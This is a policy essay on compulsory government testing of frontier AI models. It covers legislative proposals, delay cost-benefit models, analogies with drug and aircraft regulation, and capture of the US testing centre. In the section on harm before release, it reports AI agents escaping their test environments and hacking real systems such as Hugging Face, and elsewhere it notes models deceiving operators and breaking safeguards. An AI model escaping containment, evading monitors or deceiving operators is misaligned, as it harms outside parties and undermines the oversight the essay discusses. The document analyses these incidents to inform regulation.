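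Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes that NIST set standards and that the government and private testers continuously check models against them. An aide suggested leaving weapons-related testing to government experts and letting private testers look for models that deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This resembles the mixed system described earlier. Her plan lacks an enforcement mechanism, however, so it is unclear whether it includes a duty to fix.

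The Senate made little progress that autumn. Negotiators drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill backed by the Democratic senator Mark Warner, who vowed to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

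Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, so the defeat doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto bills. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety laws, but considers the laws' scope and timing uncertain. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

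### OpenAI's case for compulsory testing

OpenAI published a plan for compulsory testing on the day Trump signed his order. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that elected governments should set the rules and the pace of AI development. Like DSIT, OpenAI cited the government's classified knowledge. It was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, because officials have no reliable way to tell how far this has gone.

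The plan would begin by giving the US centre more money, staff and secure computing. Once the centre was ready, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend fixes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and say what it had done about them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that nobody had evaluated.

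This proposal combines a duty to give access with a duty to publish. It would greatly reduce the problem of hidden quality, since a careless developer could no longer stay silent and customers could compare results. The limit on federal purchases would add some commercial pressure. But if a test found a danger that buyers don't care about, the developer could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed, and carry on. OpenAI would rely partly on liability to prevent this, and opposes giving developers blanket protection from lawsuits. The proposal would therefore still have all the weaknesses of liability for very large harms.

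The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, finds that the plan would bind developers only as far as the centre could keep up with their releases. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and the institute warns that Congress might do this before federal testing is ready. Congress could replace the state laws in a day, but building a testing agency and agreeing on methods would take years, and in the meantime there might be no working rules at either the state or federal level.

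OpenAI returned to the subject three months later in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, urged Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, arguing that frontier companies still largely write their own rules. OpenAI has an obvious interest in which rules Congress picks.

Anthropic would accept more state power. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published eight days after OpenAI's plan, would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn on research. It offers legislators several ways to block or deter unsafe models. Under one option, an agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The agency could act only on specific grounds, such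 as a missing report or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. Legislators could also require the agency to go to court, with temporary orders for emergencies.

Limits like these would have made the June export ban much harder to impose. They would also make the evaluator very powerful, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer picked a lenient evaluator, the agency might have no grounds to intervene. To address this danger, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors.

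### The case against compulsion

Rand Paul objected to the kill switch bill, arguing that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Legislators can mostly avoid such broad requirements by limiting a testing law to a few developers, as both OpenAI and Anthropic propose. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but compulsory access would probably be a better way to study them, because a committee without it would have to rely on what companies chose to tell it.

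*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that the Hawley and Blumenthal bill could let the government use its findings to nationalise a model it judged too dangerous. It argues that fewer people will build advanced AI if they might lose their company by succeeding. This is a serious objection to a power of seizure, but a much weaker one to a duty to let testers in.

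Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued for open-weight models, which they say increase competition and help defenders. 高 reports that they oppose early restrictions on models because these could leave the market to a few closed companies. A licensing requirement would be hardest on developers of open models, who can't promise to monitor or repair a model that strangers run on their own computers. Google prefers an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the federal government, that would check voluntary audits.

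Compulsory testing could also make companies less cooperative, and testers rely on their cooperation to get versions of a model with reduced safeguards and to learn how its defences work. A company that has to submit to a test, and may have to act on the result, might hand over only what the law requires. Legislators could list the necessary kinds of access in the law, but testers often discover what they need halfway through an evaluation. This is a good reason to keep informal testing alongside the compulsory kind, and to write the access rules broadly.

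There is also no agreed way to measure some of the dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement lack accepted tests, and that even tests of cyber and weapons-related abilities remain unsettled. An official who has to order a repair or refuse a release on such evidence will sometimes be wrong, and a court may overturn the decision. This is less of a problem with compulsory access, because a poor test then wastes time and may mislead people but doesn't by itself keep a useful model off the market. Compulsory access would also give testers a regular supply of models on which to improve their methods.

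## The objection that state testing is too slow

A compulsory test would also let officials delay releases. Critics say this would keep useful products from people and help foreign rivals catch up, and that the results would be out of date before the testers had finished. These worries shaped the American order of June 2026. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that the White House cancelled a first signing, that President Trump said he feared the order would stifle American companies' lead over China, and that the White House then cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

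Developers now release models so often that they can replace one before a 90-day review of it ends. In autumn 2026 Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that the fourth, Neon, replaced Argon, which Google had released on 1 October. A 90-day review of Argon begun that day would have ended about six weeks after Neon replaced it.

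But companies also miss their own release dates. Google's chief executive had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the company had still not released it by early September (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks, longer than the American review window, because its safeguards weren't ready (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A month's delay is therefore well within what developers sometimes accept for their own reasons.

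### What a month of delay costs

Suppose each day without a new model costs society $0.1bn, and a test takes 30 days. The model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that would do $1tn of damage, so the expected damage is $10bn. The test wrongly fails 5% of sound models, which then wait another 30 days. The table shows expected gains and losses in billions of dollars, for a good test and a poor one.

| | Test catches 60% of flaws | Test catches 30% of flaws |
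|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | 6.00 | 3.00 |
| First 30 days of delay | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Extra delay for sound models | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Net result | 2.85 | −0.15 |

Whether a test is too slow depends on its accuracy as well as its length. In this invented example, one day of delay costs as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 saves $6bn, so it is worthwhile unless the catch rate falls by at least 60 percentage points. Even a perfect 90-day test would gain only $0.85bn. But if a further cut to 20 days lowered the catch rate from 60% to 45%, it would save $1bn and lose $1.5bn.

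The example attributes the whole delay to state testing, although the developer may be running its own tests during the same month. The $0.1bn must measure society's loss, which is smaller than the developer's because customers can keep using last month's model or buy a rival's. The example also assumes that finding a flaw prevents all of the damage, when the developer might not manage to fix it, or an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability might appear a few months later. But it also leaves out the value of what testers learn for the next model and of the warning that defenders get.

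### What happened with medicines

There is no good data on how speed affects AI testing, so the nearest evidence comes from drug regulation, which is only an analogy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a drug before a company can sell it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees that help pay for reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide most applications by a deadline.

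*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline later had more safety problems. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later got the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages amount to roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases can change them noticeably.

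*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then did worse. It suggests that reviewers ran short of time for the last discussions, including those about warning labels. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered errors in the data, controlled for other differences between the drugs, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong. The link between deadlines and unsafe drugs is plausible but unproven.

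The gains from faster drug review look larger than the losses in safety. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) sets out a method for weighing faster access to drugs against reduced safety. In a later summary of the results, Philipson and Sun put the benefit of faster review at $18bn to $31bn, and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6bn to $16.6bn. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), put the gain at 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and the loss at most at about 56,000.

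The estimate of harm is the weak point, because it relied on problems that people reported to the FDA, and many go unreported. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, caused heart attacks. Estimates of how many Americans it killed range from about 1,300 to more than 38,000. If the higher figure is right, and each victim lost about 16 years, then Vioxx alone took about 600,000 years of life, roughly twice the highest estimate of what faster review saved. A slower review might not have stopped Vioxx, so the case isn't simply evidence against speed. But it shows how a single mistake can outweigh years of good decisions, and supporters of AI testing worry about mistakes that are bigger and rarer still.

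The two sets of findings are compatible, because the 1992 law provided money for staff and also set deadlines. Extra reviewers could account for much of the gain, and the deadlines for some of the harm. Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. For AI, that would mean hiring enough testers to finish in 30 days before making that deadline binding.

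### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one, but if a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

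Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes an initial 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 when it grows 1.8 points faster. The better technology spreads more slowly because the damage it could do grows along with its abilities, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

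In this model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage they do to others. A tax set separately for each sector would correct this, but regulators rarely know enough to set one. Banning the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen would at least be better than doing nothing.

This supports a 30-day test less than it first appears to. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, a month without a disaster lowers the 20% probability only to about 19.9%, so waiting alone provides almost no information. A test is worth the delay only if it reveals in weeks what would otherwise take years to find out, and a good enough test would be a reason to adopt faster.

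*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) objects that the case for delay depends on "lab learning", in which people discover the harms without using the technology. If people can discover the harms only through use, delaying use also delays the discovery. Suppose an AI system brings $1bn of benefits in each of two years, but there is a 30% chance that it also does $4bn of damage a year. Using it for one year loses $0.2bn on average, but shows whether the damage is real, and people can stop if it is. The 70% chance of a harmless second year is worth $0.7bn, so trying the system gains $0.5bn on average overall. If people can't stop after the first year, they lose $0.4bn on average over the two years.

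Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use in a few sectors might teach people something, and they say their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Which side is right seems to depend on whether a harm can be studied before release and reversed afterwards. Laboratory tests can't show how millions of teenagers will respond to a chatbot, but a company can change the chatbot within a week. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model can break into a simulated network, and nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo a pandemic. State institutes mostly test for harms that can be studied in advance but are hard to reverse, so Gans's argument is weakest against their tests.

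A limited release can combine the two ways of learning, because a few customers use the model for real while the developer can still withdraw it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a similar policy by a different argument. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In the paper's model, this achieves the best outcome for society, which a tax can't do, partly because the regulator doesn't know what risks the developer expects.

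### Foreign rivals

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post on an early version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, argues that the case for speed is stronger if a rival nation has worse values and less reliable safety procedures. It also warns that a central regulator could push AI into open-source forms that are harder to monitor. The American framework creates this risk because it covers only closed models.

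A delay helps rivals less if it holds up only releases and not development. If every American model reaches the public 30 days late but developers keep working on the next one during the review, the tenth model is also 30 days late, not 300. The open-weight models that the UK institute tested for cyber ability trailed closed models by four to seven months. If Chinese developers are that far behind American ones, a 30-day review would use up about 14% to 25% of the American lead in products on sale. A 90-day review would use up about 40% to 75%, which is a good reason for having cut it.

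The lead in research would shrink much less, because a developer can use its new model internally while officials test it. The developer would lose a month's sales and perhaps some customers. Queues could lengthen the delay. If American officials insist on finishing before the UK institute starts, as the White House reportedly did in September, two 30-day tests take 60 days instead of 30.

### Ways to save time

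Testers can start before the model is finished. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. An evaluator who has followed a model through training already knows its tools and weak points, and needs to check only what changed at the end. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes the US centre's agreements with five developers. These agreements save the centre from negotiating access for each model, but they do not amount to employee-like access.

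Automation also speeds up testing for known dangers. A model takes about 15 hours to work through the UK institute's Zero Energy range, and testers can run many copies at once, so they could repeat that test on a new model within a day or two, though eliciting the model's full capabilities takes longer. Building a new range takes months, so automation doesn't help much when a model poses a new danger.

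Some test results stay useful after the next model appears. If a test shows that one model can take over a company network, its successors can probably do it too, and defenders need to know. The UK institute's Mythos results took six days, but they would still have been useful to a bank after six weeks. Findings about safeguards go out of date faster because developers keep changing the safeguards.

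The biggest saving would come from testing fewer models at full length. In the invented example, if a model had a 0.1% chance of the flaw instead of 1%, a 30-day test would cost $3.15bn and prevent only $0.6bn of expected damage. The test is worth its cost only if the chance of the flaw is above about 0.5%. So it makes sense to screen every model briefly and hold back only those that look dangerous for a full test.

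Size and price are poor guides to which models need closer testing. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* places Neon just behind "larger, slower models", but Google also claims that a version of Neon for cyber defenders set new records for finding software flaws, as Free Press Journal reports. A threshold based on tested abilities would catch a model like this, even if one based on size missed it.

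Finally, the law can let a developer release its model if the testers miss their deadline, as OpenAI's plan and the American AI Security Act would. With the 60% test, a default release after 30 days leaves society better off only if the agency completes more than about half of its tests on time. If it completes fewer, the rule delays most releases by a month without a completed test.

A deadline may also push testers to deliver a quick, shallow result rather than ask for more time. Carpenter and colleagues point out that people notice immediately when an agency misses a deadline, while the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear. Allowing testers one extension, with a published reason, would reduce the temptation to rush without permitting endless delay.

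### Models that do harm before release

Other critics think testing before release comes too late, because developers have already used their strongest models internally for months. According to a company report cited by Fudan University, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's internal software as of May 2026.

Outsiders have already suffered from this. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also escaped internal test environments that summer, and that some hacked real systems.

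The invented example assumes that all the damage happens after release. If half of it happened earlier, too soon for the test to prevent it, the good test would prevent only $3bn of expected damage, and society would lose $0.15bn by running it. The good test would then be worth no more than the poor one in the table.

Some developers have begun to hold models back internally. Anthropic limited its own employees' use of the model it postponed in November, and plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to train the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress could empower the US centre to decide when training should pause. The FRONTIER Act would also make developers report on the risks of internal use, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. These reports would not replace tests, but officials could use them to decide which models to ask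 about.

Testing before internal use would slow a developer down more than testing before release, because the developer couldn't use the new model for research while it waited. The objection about foreign rivals would then be serious. Two weeks lost on every generation would add up, since each model helps to build the next. A short automated test of whether the model attacks other systems or evades its monitors would be easier to justify before internal use than a full 30-day review. Tests for help with biological weapons could mostly wait until the company was ready to let outsiders use the model, unless it planned to give many of its own staff a version without safeguards.

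## The objection that testing bodies are captured

The more power a testing body has, the more reason others have to influence it. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and have it run for their own benefit. Critics of AI testing make this complaint about developers, but they also use the word "capture" for control by politicians and for rules that let big developers keep out smaller rivals. In the United States in 2026, the evidence that politicians controlled the testers was much stronger than the evidence that developers did.

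### What would count as evidence

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people see capture far too readily. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, so it proves little that a company gained from one, or that it had a motive to seek it. To show that an industry has captured a regulator, they ask for three things:

- a definition of the public interest that is clear enough for others to dispute
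- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A testing body makes few rules, so any shift would mostly appear in what it tests and publishes.

| Form of capture | How it would work | What would be good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industry influence | Testers go easy on developers because they need access, knowledge and staff from them | A developer pressed for a change and the testers softened or dropped a finding |
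| Political control | Officials choose, fund and direct the testers | Officials hid a danger from the public, or used a test to punish a company |
| Exclusion of rivals | Testing costs small developers more, relative to their size | Large developers pushed for a burden on rivals that made nobody safer |

Political control is the hardest to judge, because elected governments are supposed to direct their agencies. A president who moves a testing body from one department to another, for example, is not capturing it.

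Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public is worse off. Suppose an institute costs $80m a year and, without interference, would prevent $400m of expected harm a year. If interference halves the harm prevented, the institute is still worth $120m a year more than it costs. But if legislators also drop a law because the institute exists, and that law would have prevented another $150m of harm a year, the public is $30m a year worse off than with no institute.

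In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars often quote the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen.

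### How developers could influence their testers

A developer that dislikes a test report can decline to offer its next model for testing. Testers also need developers to explain how a model's safeguards work, and both recruit from the same small group of specialists. Paul Christiano, the US centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

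People who join a regulator from a company may continue to see problems as the company does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". It needs no bribe, and the regulator may not notice it. In AI, this influence could work in either direction, because researchers who leave a developer to work on safety may worry about its models more than the public does.

The American centre also has conflicting duties. NIST describes it as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) notes that when the Commerce Department reorganised the centre in 2025, it told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If the centre finds a serious flaw in an American model, it gives foreign governments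 a reason to regulate that model.

None of this shows that developers have changed a result. The UK institute reported that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested and that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software in a simulation, neither of which flatters a developer. However, its Trends Report left out the names of the models, which spared some companies embarrassment. If the institute omitted the names to keep its access, that would be a mild form of industry influence, but it would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard unless developers had pressed for the omission.

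In America, OpenAI and other companies urged officials to preserve the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. It was White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, who warned that excessive testing could slow deployment.

OpenAI's support for the centre is partly self-interested, since it also wants federal rules to replace state laws. Carpenter and Moss describe this kind of replacement as a familiar route to "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken regulation instead of using it against rivals. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. If Congress overrode state AI laws before the centre could test properly, the effect would be similar.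 But to call this capture, critics would need evidence that OpenAI wants weaker rules and not just uniform ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the company it oversees. It lets employees on aircraft makers' payrolls check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 such employees.

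Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made it much more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings then triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

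The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In its harsher final report of September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with delegated duties said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging.

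An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary did not blame delegation, concluding in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. Congress still tightened the system that December, requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and banning companies from interfering with their work.

The overruled specialists are better evidence of capture than MCAS, because in their case the company acted and the regulator gave way. With MCAS, the FAA mostly lacked information, which can happen to an honest regulator. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* describes work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who finds that regulators in very complex industries may appear to favour companies simply because they depend on those companies for specialised knowledge.

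An AI institute would repeat the FAA's mistake if it let a developer's staff run the tests and only read their reports. The UK institute runs its own tests, which helps protect against this. But the FAA had decades of experience and the power to ground aircraft, and it still failed to supervise the work it delegated. A small AI institute with a 30-day deadline would be under similar pressure to accept a developer's own results.

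### The American centre in 2026

The US centre lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. Days later the White House told him to resign, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked somebody else while Burns was still completing the formalities.

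His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, and the administration didn't say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

Officials also restricted what the centre could publish. In May they had it take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order on frontier AI. Some officials saw this as a bid for control by Cairncross and his allies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, asking them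 to let the centre publish as much as possible.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) overstated the case when it reported on 8 November that the centre, CAISI, had stopped publishing its research. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and, with UK AISI, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) two weeks later. According to NIST, CAISI is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities.

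But GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese. So were the models in several assessments CAISI published before the halt, including its reports on DeepSeek in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that autumn. One innocent explanation is that anyone can test an open-weight model without signing a confidentiality agreement. The reports don't look like propaganda either, since CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

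Accurate reports can still mislead if they cover only one country's products. The Kimi K3 assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so readers could not tell how well those safeguards would have worked. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the UK institute and none found by the American centre. Outsiders can't tell whether the American centre found less or its findings stayed secret.

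In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press (AP) described a looser arrangement, in which two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but the AP article gives no example of this.

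Supporters argue that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. This is plausible, because the centre had little influence where it was. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, yet had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president. The centre's regular budget has been $10m three years in a row, although a loan added $5m in 2026.

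Kratsios may also have become more sympathetic. In July 2025 he complained that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST to make it a safety-testing agency, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. A year later he told a House committee that the centre needed resources to recruit testers, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Britain's experience suggests that testers can work closely with the head of government without being silenced. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet the institute still publishes unflattering results about named American models.

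So the White House controls the American centre, and the public learns less as a result. Whether this is capture depends on the reason. Officials may have had good security reasons for withholding particular results, but a general halt to publication is harder to defend, because the centre could have removed the dangerous details and published the rest.

### Using tests against a company

Some critics fear that officials could use early access to punish a developer they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the vague criteria in Trump's June order could allow "weaponization against companies". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises a similar concern about the order's secrecy.

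The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why some people worry about capture. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation usually associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged this in court.

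Just over three months later, Trump's order let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as covered frontier models. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director can consult other Pentagon officials about the decision, according to the think tank IAPS. The reviewing agencies also help choose which partners get a model early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A hostile official could therefore delay early access for a company's partners, or use a flaw found in testing to justify a ban.

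The June export controls on Anthropic's models are consistent with this fear but don't confirm it. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new models that month, and it lifted Anthropic's restrictions within about three weeks. General alarm about cyberattacks would explain both decisions.

Even if this fear is mistaken, it can keep developers out of voluntary testing. Suppose a model earns $500m a week, and its developer thinks that showing it to the government early carries a 20% chance of a three-week ban. The expected loss is $300m, which is a strong reason not to take part. Officials would then learn less about the companies that distrust them than about the rest.

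### Rules that shut out smaller rivals

A compulsory test could also protect large developers from competition. If each test costs a developer $5m in staff time and delay, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $5bn, but 25% for one earning $20m. Large companies might come to like such a rule even if they opposed it at first. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested in 1992 that this had happened in the American textile industry, where big firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust standard once they had met it. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support would explain the firms' silence just as well.

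The exclusion argument is weak when applied to the main proposals for AI. OpenAI's plan covers only the most capable models, and Anthropic's covers only developers with very large revenue or research budgets, so the leading companies would bear the cost. Common rules would also ease the race between those companies, which gives them a reason to want such rules that is unrelated to small rivals. A large developer lobbying for a lower threshold, or for a test method that only it could afford, would be better evidence of exclusion.

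The argument is stronger for open-weight models, which a licensing requirement would burden most, and for foreign models. NDTV reported that the Trump administration was exploring ways to restrict Chinese open models. Sacks objected that regulation should address security risks, not shield American companies from competition.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 doesn't settle whether testing bodies are captured. On average the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It gained full control of a target in none of the 41 exploit tasks, while the American models averaged 20. If officials banned Kimi K3 for its cyber ability while stronger American models stayed on sale, it would be reasonable to suspect protectionism. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a weaker open model could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger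 closed one.

The voluntary American framework may exclude newcomers more than a compulsory law with published rules would. The criteria are secret, so developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026). A company that already works with the security agencies can probably guess, but a start-up can't.

A shortage of testers could have the same effect. If big customers start to require a state test and the centre has time only for the best-known companies, smaller ones will lose sales even though no rule excludes them. The centre could prevent some of this by running its existing automated tests free for any developer that asks.

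### Remedies and what each would fix

| Remedy | Industry influence | Political control | Exclusion of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure funding | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fixed term for the director | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to publish | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on moving between tester and developer | Yes | No | No |
| Separating the body that sets the standard from the one that applies it | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the criteria are public |

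Several years of guaranteed funding would make it harder for politicians to punish testers through the budget, and would pay for tests of smaller companies' models. Congress could raise the money through fees on developers, but the law would have to set the amount so that the companies couldn't bargain over it. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would give it some of the same protection.

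A fixed term might have protected Burns, but it wouldn't have kept Fall from resigning. Congress may not be able to guarantee a fixed term anyway, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could fire the head of the federal consumer finance regulator at will.

A duty to publish would help most with the problems of 2026. The law could give testers a deadline for a public summary and let them withhold dangerous details if they disclosed the omission and explained it. The duty should cover both American and foreign models. The threshold for review can also be partly public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

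Limits on changing jobs would make hiring much harder for the centre, which already struggles to compete with private salaries. Kratsios wants specialists to come to government for "tours of duty", and few would come if they couldn't return to industry. A narrower rule could bar staff from testing a former employer's models for two years, and from discussing a job with a developer whose model they are testing. Under such a rule, Burns could have led the centre and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy.

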